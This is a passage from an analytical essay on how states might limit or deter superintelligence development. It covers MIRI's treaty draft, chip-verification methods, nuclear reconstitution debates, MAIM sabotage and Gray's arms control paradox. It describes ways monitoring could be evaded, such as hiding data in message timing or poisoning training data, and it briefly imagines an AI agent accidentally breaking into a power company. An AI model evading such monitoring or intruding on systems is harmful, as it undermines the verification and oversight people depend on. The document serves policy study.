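The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a complete halt because, according to its *Summary* (2026), catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The agreement would let people keep using today's AI but prohibit anyone from training much more capable systems.

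Members would declare every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (an NVIDIA chip used as a unit of computing power) and keep it in a facility open to monitoring. Training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would be illegal, and members would have to report those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ operations, so someone with a cluster too small to declare could break that limit only very slowly. The same 16 chips could reach the reporting threshold in 18 days.

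Inspectors would follow chips from the factory to the data centre and check that operators used them only for permitted work. The draft also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Sensors are little use for detecting such research, so the coalition would depend more on interviews with researchers and on whistleblowers. If members had credible evidence of a violation, they could start with trade restrictions and might eventually resort to sabotage or force.

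A fixed limit on training is simpler to police than Plan A in one way, because Plan A's inspectors would have to enforce a ceiling that keeps changing. A fixed limit has some of the advantage that Altmann saw in total bans.

But a halt makes hidden chips more valuable. Under Plan A, a secret project has to compete with a much larger and steadily improving open one, whereas the MIRI draft freezes the open systems, so even a slow secret project eventually gets ahead. The MIRI draft accepts this risk because it holds that any superintelligence would be a disaster, even for its owner. A government that thought it could control a superintelligence would disagree.

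Scher and colleagues say in the July 2026 version that they believe their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They add that advances in AI could make it less effective, and that the political will does not yet exist.

### Who would inspect

Under Plan A, the two rivals mostly inspect each other, while the MIRI draft creates a technical body to act for the coalition. Others have proposed an international agency. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons.

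An international inspection agency could help smaller states, which cannot afford their own inspectors and may not trust a great power's. Its findings could also make violations harder for the violator's friends to ignore. I doubt that it would resolve much between two equal powers, because each would want its own evidence before deciding whether to stay within the limits, and either could reject a finding against it. The International Atomic Energy Agency mainly inspects states without nuclear weapons, while Washington and Moscow inspected each other's missiles themselves.

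### Counting chips and checking their work

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods in three groups. Some, such as satellite images, energy monitoring and customs data, need no permission from the inspected state. Others, such as visits to data centres and chip factories, require the state to grant access. The rest depend on features of the chips.

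Counting chips takes little new technology. Inspectors can compare the identifier on each chip with a register, and cameras at the gates can show whether any chips leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates both jobs as highly feasible, with chip counts possible in under a year and joint monitoring of the gates in under two years. The 1991 START treaty similarly let American and Soviet inspectors keep a permanent watch at the gates of certain missile plants.

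Outsiders can already do part of the counting. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification methods, cites public databases that show who owns AI chips and where the largest data centres are.

 The research group Epoch AI maintains both.

A chip could also report its own location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats this as the high-tech alternative to visits, which could begin immediately but require each side to admit the other's inspectors. The closest existing system is US export controls, and some chips may be getting past them. In November 2026 the US government was investigating a case of possible chip smuggling, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

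Knowing where the chips are does not show how they are being used, because the same chips can run an existing model or train a new one. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals, such as the number of operations in a training run, are too coarse to reveal covert work, so inspectors need records of the work itself.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes one method, which would put a device called a network tap on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The tap computes a hash of the passing data, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but does not show what they contain. The inspected country keeps the data and hands over only the fingerprints. Later, an auditor picks some fingerprints and asks for the matching data, which go to a secure facility for checking. The country cannot send innocent data instead, because the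 fingerprints would not match.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes checking declared work on computers with no outside connection. These computers repeat a random sample of the work and compare the results. For a training run, they could start from one saved version of the model and test whether the declared training produces the next.

Sampling reduces the number of records an auditor has to check. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the auditor checks *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When 1% are false, 300 checks give a 95% chance, but reaching the same chance when 0.1% are false takes about 3,000.

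The calculation assumes that all the work leaves a record. A cheat might use spare chips for secret training and smuggle out the result, perhaps by slightly varying the timing of ordinary messages. The fingerprinting proposal adds a gateway that removes these hidden signals. The inspected country also has to be sure that the taps are not being used to steal its secrets. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, suggests making the taps simple enough for the country to examine and letting it copy everything they send out. Inspectors would still learn some things even if the taps were secure, which is a separate problem.

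Engineers have built only parts of this. *Fides*, which describes an open-source test version of a network tap, summarises a progress report by Amodo Design, a company prototyping the hardware for Plan A. Of 17 engineering tasks, Amodo listed four as active, six not started, seven not on track and one uncertain. These add up to 18, so one task may appear twice. The uncertain task is wiping a computer's memory to show that it contains no secret work. In an early test, wiping one rack took about 24 hours and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

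Alexander expects the monitoring equipment to take one or two years to prepare. That looks optimistic because so many tasks have not started, although more money could speed them up. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and funding government research programmes on verification. In an interview introduced by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo also called for work on monitoring devices, kits for existing data centres and auditing tools.

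Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually allow verification while exposing less information. These are mathematical proofs that a computation followed the stated rules, and they reveal nothing else about it. The tap system's design keeps them as a fallback in case they mature, since proving something as large as a modern training run still takes far too much computation.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and his colleagues proposed six layers of checks, so that no single device has to be perfect. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate equipment such as network taps and sensors that measure power use, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. If three independent checks each missed a violation 30% of the time, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. Real checks are less independent, because one government could try to defeat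 them all at once. Baker's team also warned that some of the technology had yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, raise the more basic problem that no instrument can show that an AI system will not do harm. Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements. For example, they could distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the similar-looking SS-25 by measuring neutrons. The lack of a comparable instrument for AI is a serious problem for a treaty about how AI behaves, but much less of one for a limit on how many chips a country uses or how long it trains a model.

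### Hidden chips, better algorithms and robots

A country can prove that it has 100,000 chips by showing them to an inspector, but this does not prove that it has no others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this asymmetry among the main difficulties of checking compliance with AI agreements. Very large data centres are hard to hide, but small ones may not be, especially if a government prepares them before the agreement takes effect.

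Better algorithms would make hidden chips more dangerous over time. Suppose that each year researchers halve the computing needed to get the same result. After about six years, the 1.5% of chips that escaped Plan A's inspectors could do what the whole stock could do at the start. The open project would have improved too, so the cheat would not gain a lead, but might still be able to build something dangerous. Alexander accepts that once an ordinary university's computers can train such a system, no agreement of this type can work.

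The MIRI draft deals with this by banning the research. Plan A makes the research public so that neither side can gain a secret lead, but publication also helps anyone with hidden chips. In the scenario, the Chinese company's discovery could help covert projects. Plan A is therefore meant to reach its goals within a decade or two. Alexander adds that agreements tend not to last much longer than that anyway. Russia suspended New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026.

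Robotic factories are the largest gap and the one closest to Gubrud's original worry. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. After ten years, the United States would have gained a ninefold advantage without either side cheating. Plan A would confine such growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor closely.

Few people have worked out how that monitoring would work. Inspectors could measure the electricity and metal entering a zone and count the robots leaving it. But a general-purpose factory might switch from making cars to making drones by changing its software. Robots that build robots could also multiply in secret, which chips cannot do. If a country hid 1.5% of its robots and the hidden stock doubled every year, the hidden robots would match the original declared stock in about six years. The case for verified limits is therefore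 stronger for AI computing than for the automated production that AI might make possible.

### What the United States and China have agreed

No government has adopted a plan like these, but the two leading AI powers have begun to talk. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After a summit in Washington a few days later, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and said it would meet by November. China described the subject as the risks and benefits of AI, according to Mint's *US-China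 AI hotline*.

The incident channel is meant to prevent misunderstandings. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese power company by accident, the United States would need a quick way to show that it had not ordered an attack. The channel could help crisis stability even without any limit on AI. But the governments still have to decide what counts as an incident and who answers the call. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo said that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents.

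In a November speech reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared tests could later help inspectors, though exchanging methods does not give anyone a right to inspect.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They were friendly, but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). They also disagreed about international rules, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China's foreign ministry had already said that it wanted the United Nations to play a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for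 global governance*. An international agency with inspectors would therefore face American opposition from the start.

In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump's belief that the United States is ahead makes him more willing to talk, in Chan's view, but it gives him less reason to accept a tie.

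The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out.

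Such a promise is much harder to check than a limit on computing. Inspectors can count the chips in a building, but they would struggle to tell whether an officer had considered a machine's recommendation or just pressed the button.

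## The argument for deterrence without inspectors

A government may keep a promise that nobody can check if it would gain nothing by breaking it. Some strategists therefore want to rely on threats rather than inspectors. The older proposal is to threaten to rebuild whatever weapons the other side rebuilds. A newer one, for AI, is to threaten to sabotage a rival's project before it succeeds.

### Factories that deter factories

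In the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, American officials proposed that an international authority own the world's dangerous nuclear plants. They knew the authority could never defend a plant against its host country. According to Ford's *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (2010), they therefore proposed spreading the plants among the major powers. If one country seized the plants on its soil, the others could seize theirs, so no country would gain much by acting first.

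The American writer Jonathan Schell took the idea further in *The Abolition* (1984). He thought disarmers had been stuck because abolishing nuclear weapons seemed to require a world government, which hardly anyone wanted. He proposed to abolish the weapons but keep the deterrence. People cannot forget how to make a bomb, so a country that broke the agreement would soon face others that had rearmed too. "Factory would deter factory," Schell wrote, "blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation." The agreement would let countries prepare for rearmament, up to a defined state of readiness.

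Suppose a country in a disarmed world considers secretly building a hundred warheads, hoping to dictate terms to everyone else for a time. If its rival can build a hundred of its own before the first country gains anything from its lead, the cheat ends up with an expensive arsenal, an armed enemy and no agreement. A government that foresees this has little reason to start. The rival's threat to rearm is also easier to believe than a threat to destroy cities, because a country facing a newly armed enemy would want weapons anyway.

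Ford, a former American envoy on nuclear non-proliferation, calls this "countervailing reconstitution". Its supporters have disagreed about how close to a finished weapon countries should stay. A 1993 study for the RAND Corporation described an arrangement in which the major powers would keep a few weapons and plan to rebuild many hundreds, or even one or two thousand, within months. In 1997 the political scientist Michael Mazarr described "virtual nuclear arsenals", in which countries would take the warheads off their missiles and store the parts. They could reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks.

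Part of the idea is now ordinary American policy. The Bush and Obama administrations both held that the United States could keep fewer spare warheads if its factories were able to make new ones. A country can also benefit from being able to build weapons it does not have. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, the American secretary of state hurried to Tokyo to reassure the Japanese, and Ford thinks the United States was keener to do so because it feared a Japanese bomb. Both cases are weak evidence about a world without finished warheads, because the United States still had thousands of them.

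The threat to rebuild also deters only a country that wants to be the sole nuclear power. Ford points out that a country might instead want nuclear weapons because its neighbour has a much stronger army. It could then prefer that both sides have nuclear weapons, so the prospect of the neighbour rearming would not deter it. This problem matters less between equals, at least until one starts to fall behind in conventional forces.

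### Schelling's nervous world

Schelling believed that a world without nuclear weapons would be more dangerous than the one it replaced. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), he complained that supporters of abolition never discussed what would happen if a major war broke out. No country had nuclear weapons in 1939 either, and the United States invented, built and used them before the war ended.

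He expected every government to start rebuilding its nuclear weapons as soon as war looked likely, because it would assume that the others would do the same. The first to finish could bomb the enemy's nuclear facilities while continuing to build its own weapons. It could also demand that the enemy let in teams to find and dismantle everything, or attack the enemy's leadership and call for surrender. It would regard any of these as self-defence. Governments would prepare for all this in peacetime, with "hair-trigger mobilization plans", lists of targets and regular drills, so every crisis would be a nuclear crisis.

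Schelling also thought governments would cheat in advance. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, and water at the bottom of a well would hide its radiation from detectors. He thought only the fear of a whistle-blower could make a government doubt that it could hide the material. In his view, a responsible government would keep some available for a crisis, or at least assume that other governments had done so.

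Disarmed countries face the reciprocal fear of surprise attack too, but they would race to rebuild their weapons before any attack. Moving first in a crisis might gain them a great deal, whereas it gains little for two countries with well-hidden missile submarines.

Other strategists had made related objections. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist of the early Cold War, suggested that a country with a clear lead in rearmament might feel it was doing the world a favour by attacking before a new balance of terror could form. Kenneth Waltz, who generally thought nuclear weapons kept the peace, did not believe that factories could deter anyone. He worried that an aggressor might quickly seize a city such as Hamburg before its enemies could rearm. Once they had their bombs, a nuclear war to get one city back would look absurd.

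Mazarr replied that governments were very unlikely to plan to launch weapons as soon as they had reassembled them. Ford was unconvinced, since a government can abandon its doctrine when it has a brief chance to disarm its enemy. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command systems, argued that once both sides had some forces ready, those forces would calm a rebuilding race. Ford asked why countries should give up ready weapons if they have this effect. Blair's point is a better argument for keeping a few well-protected weapons than for keeping none.

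### Replies to Schelling

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group that supports disarmament, published a reply on its blog. Bollfrass (2009) argued in *Freezer Burn, Part II* that Schelling overrated what a handful of bombs can do, because nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities and destroying cities does not win wars. In the American Civil War, the Union burned Atlanta and captured Richmond, but the war ended only when the Confederate armies faced certain defeat. Bollfrass thought that the major powers would have to accept this before they disarmed, and that they would also have arranged a swift conventional response to any violation. They would therefore be less tempted to rearm in a crisis and less frightened if a rival did.

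The history of bombing cities doesn't really rebut Schelling's argument, because the winner of his race would aim first at the loser's bomb factories, and a small number of nuclear weapons might be very effective against them. The conventional response is also doubtful between great powers. Ford cites the RAND researchers' view that outsiders might destroy a new arsenal in a country like North Korea, but hardly one in Russia or China.

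The political scientist Harald Müller made the more basic objection that Schelling had imagined today's world with only the nuclear weapons removed. In his view, governments that thought war likely enough to need the bomb would stop at fifty or a few hundred weapons. They would go to zero only through many small steps, settling their main disputes and giving inspectors much more access along the way. Müller was also unconvinced by the refrigerator example, because a government would have to guard its hidden plutonium and keep a team of experts in practice, and inspectors could look for the guards and the experts.

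Müller is probably right that deeply hostile governments would never give up their last nuclear weapons. But his case for disarmament assumes that the hostility has mostly gone, in which case governments would have little need for the threat to rebuild. Ford reports that Müller himself disliked virtual arsenals, partly because they would preserve organisations with an interest in preventing complete abolition. Ford describes the problem as a kind of Catch-22, because rivals who need the threat to rebuild may be too suspicious to disarm, while those who trust each other enough to disarm may not need it.

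With new weapons, however, two rivals can have very few because nobody has built them yet, even if the rivals have not reconciled. Schelling's fears then apply in full, at least where existing nuclear forces do not deter an attack.

### When rebuilding takes days

RAND's version allowed months for rebuilding, and Mazarr's only days or weeks. The difference matters a great deal. Suppose that two countries each need 180 days to build a usable force, and that one of them begins in secret. If the other notices after 30 days and starts building at once, it has 150 days before the cheat has a usable force. It can protest, disperse its factories or threaten a conventional attack, and it ends up only 30 days behind. If it notices nothing until the cheat unveils its weapons, it will have no usable force for 180 days.

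Now suppose that rebuilding takes five days. A country that needs 30 days to notice cheating gets no warning. But once the cheat reveals its weapons, the other country can rebuild its own in five days, so the longest possible monopoly falls from six months to less than a week.

Faster rearmament also makes differences between the two countries less important. Ford feared a competition over how fast each could rearm, and noted that Russia can probably make many more plutonium warhead cores than the United States. A country that works a tenth faster than its rival finishes 18 days earlier if the job takes 180 days, but only 12 hours earlier if it takes five days.

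The effect of all this on stability depends on what a country can do with a five-day monopoly. The land grab in Waltz's scenario looks less attractive if the victim can rearm within the week. But a missile can cross the world in half an hour, so five days is long enough to destroy the places where the enemy would rebuild. The threat to rebuild therefore deters little unless those places can survive an attack.

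Ford thought a deterrent kept in storage would be very hard to protect. To stop a missile already at sea, an enemy has to destroy the missile or find the submarine. If the missile, the warhead and the submarine are all in storage, the enemy can attack the warhead store, the assembly plant, the port or the roads between them, and disabling any one of these may be enough. The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz suggested putting everything in deep tunnels. Ford replied that the whole system would have to survive and work together, which parts in separate caves might not do. Ordinary automated factories scattered across a continent would probably be harder to disable than a few specialised nuclear plants, though an attacker with similar factories could also make more weapons to use against them.

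Nuclear rebuilding may also be slower than the plans suggest. The United States closed the plant that made plutonium cores for its W-88 warhead in 1989. The Los Alamos laboratory delivered its first replacement core in 2003, but none passed the official quality review until 2007. Engineers also had trouble remaking Fogbank, a classified material, because the government had kept few records of how to make it and nearly everyone who knew had retired or left. The government certified a new supply in 2008, eight years after planning began for the warhead refurbishment that required it.

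Factories that work from stored digital designs could avoid much of this forgetting, since the machines and their instructions could stay in working order. The nuclear record is therefore a poor guide to how quickly highly automated states could rearm. In a crisis, they would have very little time to check whether the other side had started rearming. If their factories could also multiply as fast as Gubrud imagined, a country that waited a day to make sure might respond too late.

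### Sabotage before the rival succeeds

Matching a rival's production works only if a country can safely come second for a while. That might not be possible with superintelligence, because the first country to have it could use it to pull even further ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) therefore proposes that states deter rivals' superintelligence projects by threatening to disable them. It calls the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

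The argument begins with a government watching a rival try to build superintelligence. If the rival succeeds, it could lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and might then be able to dominate everyone else. Both outcomes threaten the watching country's survival, so its government will try to stop the project.

The government would start by spying, perhaps by breaking into the developers' phones and office messages. It would then turn to covert sabotage. An insider might corrupt the training data, or hackers might interfere with training so that the finished model is disappointing. Training runs are unpredictable, so the victim may not realise what has happened. If sabotage fails, the government could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling system or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and as a last resort threaten things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks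 and colleagues expect that bombing would probably be unnecessary.

They think MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because large AI projects are easy to spy on and damage. They say nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and adding many more chips later would be extremely expensive. Spies and hackers could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site during the years of construction. On this view, deterrence doesn't require long treaty negotiations, only that governments recognise how vulnerable their projects are.

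Hendrycks and colleagues cite two examples to show that governments contemplate such attacks: Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But the United States attacked neither country, and both built large arsenals. This history suggests that leaders consider preventive attacks on great powers much more readily than they carry them out.

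*Superintelligence Strategy* also reports that some of the world's most powerful companies are already financing projects that aim eventually to build superintelligence. If the fear of sabotage were already deterring such projects, there would presumably be fewer of them. Defenders of MAIM could answer that no project has come close enough to alarm a rival. That may be true, but it makes MAIM an untested prediction about how governments will behave.

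Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to stay stable on its own. They want governments to make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless states. They also want better cyberweapons, so that nobody has to resort to missiles, and an understanding that neither side will fortify its data centres. The last resembles the ABM Treaty, which kept both superpowers vulnerable. They see the standoff as a way to gain time and do not intend it to last for decades.

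### Seeing a project and stopping it

One weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that MAIM requires a government to act before the harm occurs, on incomplete evidence about what a rival's computers might produce. Under mutual assured destruction, a government can wait until an attack has happened and then retaliate.

Let *p* be the government's estimate of the probability that the rival's project will lead to disaster for the government, and *L* its loss if that happens. Sabotage prevents the disaster with probability *q* but brings a loss of *c*, including any retaliation. A government that only wants to minimise its expected losses should sabotage the project if *p* is greater than *c*/(*qL*). With invented values of 100 for *L*, 10 for *c* and 50% for *q*, the threshold is 20%. If better security cuts *q* to 20%, the threshold rises to 50%.

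Critics have questioned whether anyone could estimate *p*. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, observes that mutual assured destruction has a clear red line, because each side knows it must respond to a nuclear attack. AI improves gradually, and no obvious event separates an ordinary new model from a bid for dominance. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* accepts Hendrycks and colleagues' account of the rivalry but describes their red lines as unclear and impossible to monitor. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. A government with too little information may miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

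The chance of success is just as uncertain, and MIRI also doubts that sabotage could deny a rival its progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that improving algorithms and chips does not depend on having huge numbers of chips in one place, and that researchers are learning to spread training across several sites. A country may eventually be able to go beyond today's most advanced AI without a large data centre, which would leave no obvious target. They therefore expect sabotage to slow AI down for a time but not to stop it. Hidden chips are also a problem for Plan A and the MIRI draft, but both at least provide for people to look for them.

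Cyberattacks may also become less effective. A well-funded project could use its own AI to find and repair flaws in its software, and it would have strong reason to watch its staff closely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that even countries at war have seldom severely damaged a chosen target with a cyberattack. If hacking and covert sabotage stopped working, missiles would be the only serious threat left. A government might then wrongly conclude that a data centre was training a dangerous system, fire at it and start a nuclear war.

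Cheaper and better cyberweapons would reduce the need for missiles, but they would also give a government reason to attack projects that were almost certainly harmless, and its rival could do the same. In the invented example, cutting the cost of sabotage from 10 to 1 lowers the threshold for attacking from 20% to 2%.

The threat also has to be believable to the country it is meant to deter. A government that regards superintelligence as hype may not believe that anyone would risk a war to prevent it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that MAIM works only if both sides already take the danger seriously. Even one official who has not understood the threat could cause deterrence to fail, as a local commander nearly did in the Cuban missile crisis.

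Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, in reply to critics, that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. In their view, capable countries would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and the right measures could turn this impulse into a stable form of deterrence. This is a good answer to anyone who hopes that states will leave each other's projects alone, but not to those who doubt that sabotage would work, because a government can be determined to stop a project and still not know where it is.

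The risk of escalation is harder to judge. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an unrestrained AI race would also increase the risk of nuclear war, and they cannot say whether deterrence or the race would be worse. They think deterrence deserves more study, especially if a catastrophe seemed imminent, but they would prefer states to cooperate.

### How much verification the threats still need

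Schell's countries were supposed to stay at a defined level of readiness, so somebody would have to check that none had gone beyond it. The RAND study explicitly assumed comprehensive and intrusive inspection. Both relied on the threat to rebuild to punish cheating, but they still needed a way to detect it.

The threat may even make inspection harder. A country that wants to rebuild quickly will store components, keep its weapon designers busy and practise assembling weapons. If it practises every spring, inspectors would struggle to tell in which spring it means to keep the weapons. Ford feared a vicious circle in which doubts about verification lead countries to prepare more, which raises further doubts.

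The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a ban without inspectors. Supporters of virtual arsenals find it encouraging, because states agreed to give up weapons that many of them could easily make. But Ford notes that some members have quietly kept weapons programmes, and he doubts that nuclear powers would accept a ban on such terms.

Schelling thought that if a crisis broke out in a disarmed world, the rivals "might, just might" agree to rearm together. Each would quickly build a small deterrent force, and the inspectors who had been checking disarmament would check that neither side built more. This could remove the fear of losing a race to rearm, but only if inspectors were already in place when the crisis began.

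MAIM starts with espionage, a form of unilateral monitoring. Hendrycks and colleagues also want inspections, and they expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept them. An inspector could show that a data centre was only running services for the public, which would give its owner some protection from attack. In the invented example, a government that put the danger at 25% would attack, but it would hold back if an inspection lowered its estimate to 5%. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest, as a speculative idea, that an AI system might examine a project's code on site and report only whether the project broke the rules.

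Threats come closest to replacing inspectors when both sides already have retaliatory forces that would survive an attack. Neither side then has to know about every weapon its rival has hidden, because the rival would still face destruction if it attacked. Satellites and spies might then be enough to detect a build-up large enough to matter. Schell and Mazarr wanted to do without ready retaliatory weapons, and MAIM does not provide them. Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's project early, which works only if somebody finds the project in time.

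## The argument for keeping a lead and building defences

A government that doubts both its rival's promises and its own ability to find a hidden project in time can instead try to keep a lead in weapons and build defences in case deterrence fails. Strategists who recommend this think arms control between serious rivals fails for political reasons that better sensors and more inspectors would not remove.

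### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray concluded in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control "is either impossible or unimportant" (quoted in Payne, 2020, *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*). He argued that countries arm because they have quarrels. A worse quarrel increases their need to limit weapons, but also makes them less willing to give up weapons they may have to use. Once they settle the quarrel they can easily sign a treaty, but by then the treaty has little danger left to reduce. Gray called this the arms control paradox. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, illustrates the paradox with Britain and France, whose nuclear weapons the United States has no wish to limit by treaty.

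Gray based the paradox on the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and on the American–Soviet missile talks. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, similarly said of the missile talks that the political relationship had determined the success of arms control much more than the other way round.

The paradox leaves out rivals who are bitterly hostile but still want to avoid a nuclear war. Schelling's theory was about such rivals, and they signed the ABM Treaty in the middle of the Cold War. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain the rarity of arms treaties differently, arguing that inspections can expose too much. Bauer, writing on conventional arms after the Cold War, replies to Gray that arms control remains useful partly because it has widened to include exchanges of information and other ways of building confidence.

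Gray's followers deny that the ABM Treaty was a success. In 1972 the United States gave up the kind of heavy missile defence that McNamara had warned against. According to Trachtenberg, the Soviets' largest build-up of missiles for attacking American forces came afterwards. Brown complained in 1979 that "when we build, they build, when we cut, they build". The United States left the treaty in 2002 and agreed with Russia that same year to reduce both countries' offensive forces.

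This is good evidence that giving up defences does not by itself persuade a rival to give up missiles. It is weaker evidence against McNamara, because the United States also kept building accurate missiles after 1972, which gave the Soviets another reason to arm. The defence the United States built after 2002 was meant to stop small attacks by countries such as North Korea, and Russia could easily have overwhelmed it.

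Gray thought American officials made the deeper mistake of assuming that Soviet leaders wanted the same stability they did. Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, says the same about China and Russia today. He thinks both want to replace the existing world order, so neither wants an agreement that would preserve it. His evidence about Russia includes President Putin's own talk of an "irreconcilable struggle" for a new order. He relies more on military exercises and the nuclear build-up for his evidence about China, but a frightened government might also undertake these.

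Gubrud shared Gray's doubts about treaties between hostile states, but Gray saw no prospect of anything like Gubrud's single global regime. Gray suspected that any rational person could design a safer system, but he thought this "entirely beside the historical point", since centuries of politics had produced the present one.

### Why governments overlook cheating

In August 2026 the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that favours missile defence, published *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026), a long restatement of Gray's case. Dodge adds an explanation of why democracies respond so weakly when a rival cheats. A government that has told voters that a treaty is a success does not want to admit that the treaty has failed and that they are less safe. It therefore plays down violations to protect the treaty, and accuses anyone who objects of wanting to destroy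 arms control.

Her best example is the German battleship *Bismarck*. Germany announced a displacement of 35,000 tons, but the real figure was 41,700. A senior British naval planner who had helped negotiate the naval treaty with Germany wrote that the main safeguard against such cheating was the good faith of the signatories. The British began to realise how wrong they were only after they had sunk the ship and questioned the survivors. Even then, the Admiralty rejected its own intelligence estimates until the Soviets passed on theirs.

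Better inspection would not have helped much. As the American official Fred Iklé put it, "detecting violations is not enough". For several years after the First World War, Britain and France could send inspectors almost anywhere in Germany at any time, but they still did not enforce the limits on German arms.

Dodge finds the same reluctance in later cases. In 1983 the United States discovered a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the ABM Treaty. It called the radar a violation in 1985, but the Soviet Union admitted this only in 1989, when politics in Moscow had changed. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then waited two years to call a meeting of the commission that dealt with such disputes. Russia expanded the forbidden activity in the meantime, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

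These cases count against the view that detection is the hard part of arms control. But some of Dodge's evidence suggests that the problem goes beyond treaties. She quotes the journalist Walter Lippmann, who observed that the United States took no important measures to arm itself in response to Hitler's rearmament and conquests up to 1939. No treaty with Germany prevented it from doing so. A democracy that does not want to face a threat may ignore it with or without arms control, and would also find it hard to keep a lead.

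Dodge wants a team of sceptics to advise on every negotiation and Congress to make the government say in advance how it would respond to violations. She also wants the United States to be able to make many more plutonium cores and able to carry out a nuclear test within two years. Like Schell's factories, this last proposal relies on latent capacity to punish a rival that cheats.

### The American government and the AI race

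Gray had considerable influence in Washington. Payne reports that Gray was the only academic quoted in both the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear review and its 2019 missile defence review. There is no evidence that officials who work on AI took their views from him, but many of them also prefer winning to mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as the best human experts in every field.

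In 2026 the American government agreed to a regular dialogue with China but still rejected global regulation. This is close to what Trachtenberg recommends for nuclear weapons. He wants to keep talking to rivals, because this may reveal something about their forces, but warns against letting the talks become negotiations. The understanding about human control of military AI goes a little further than he would.

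### Drexler's leading force

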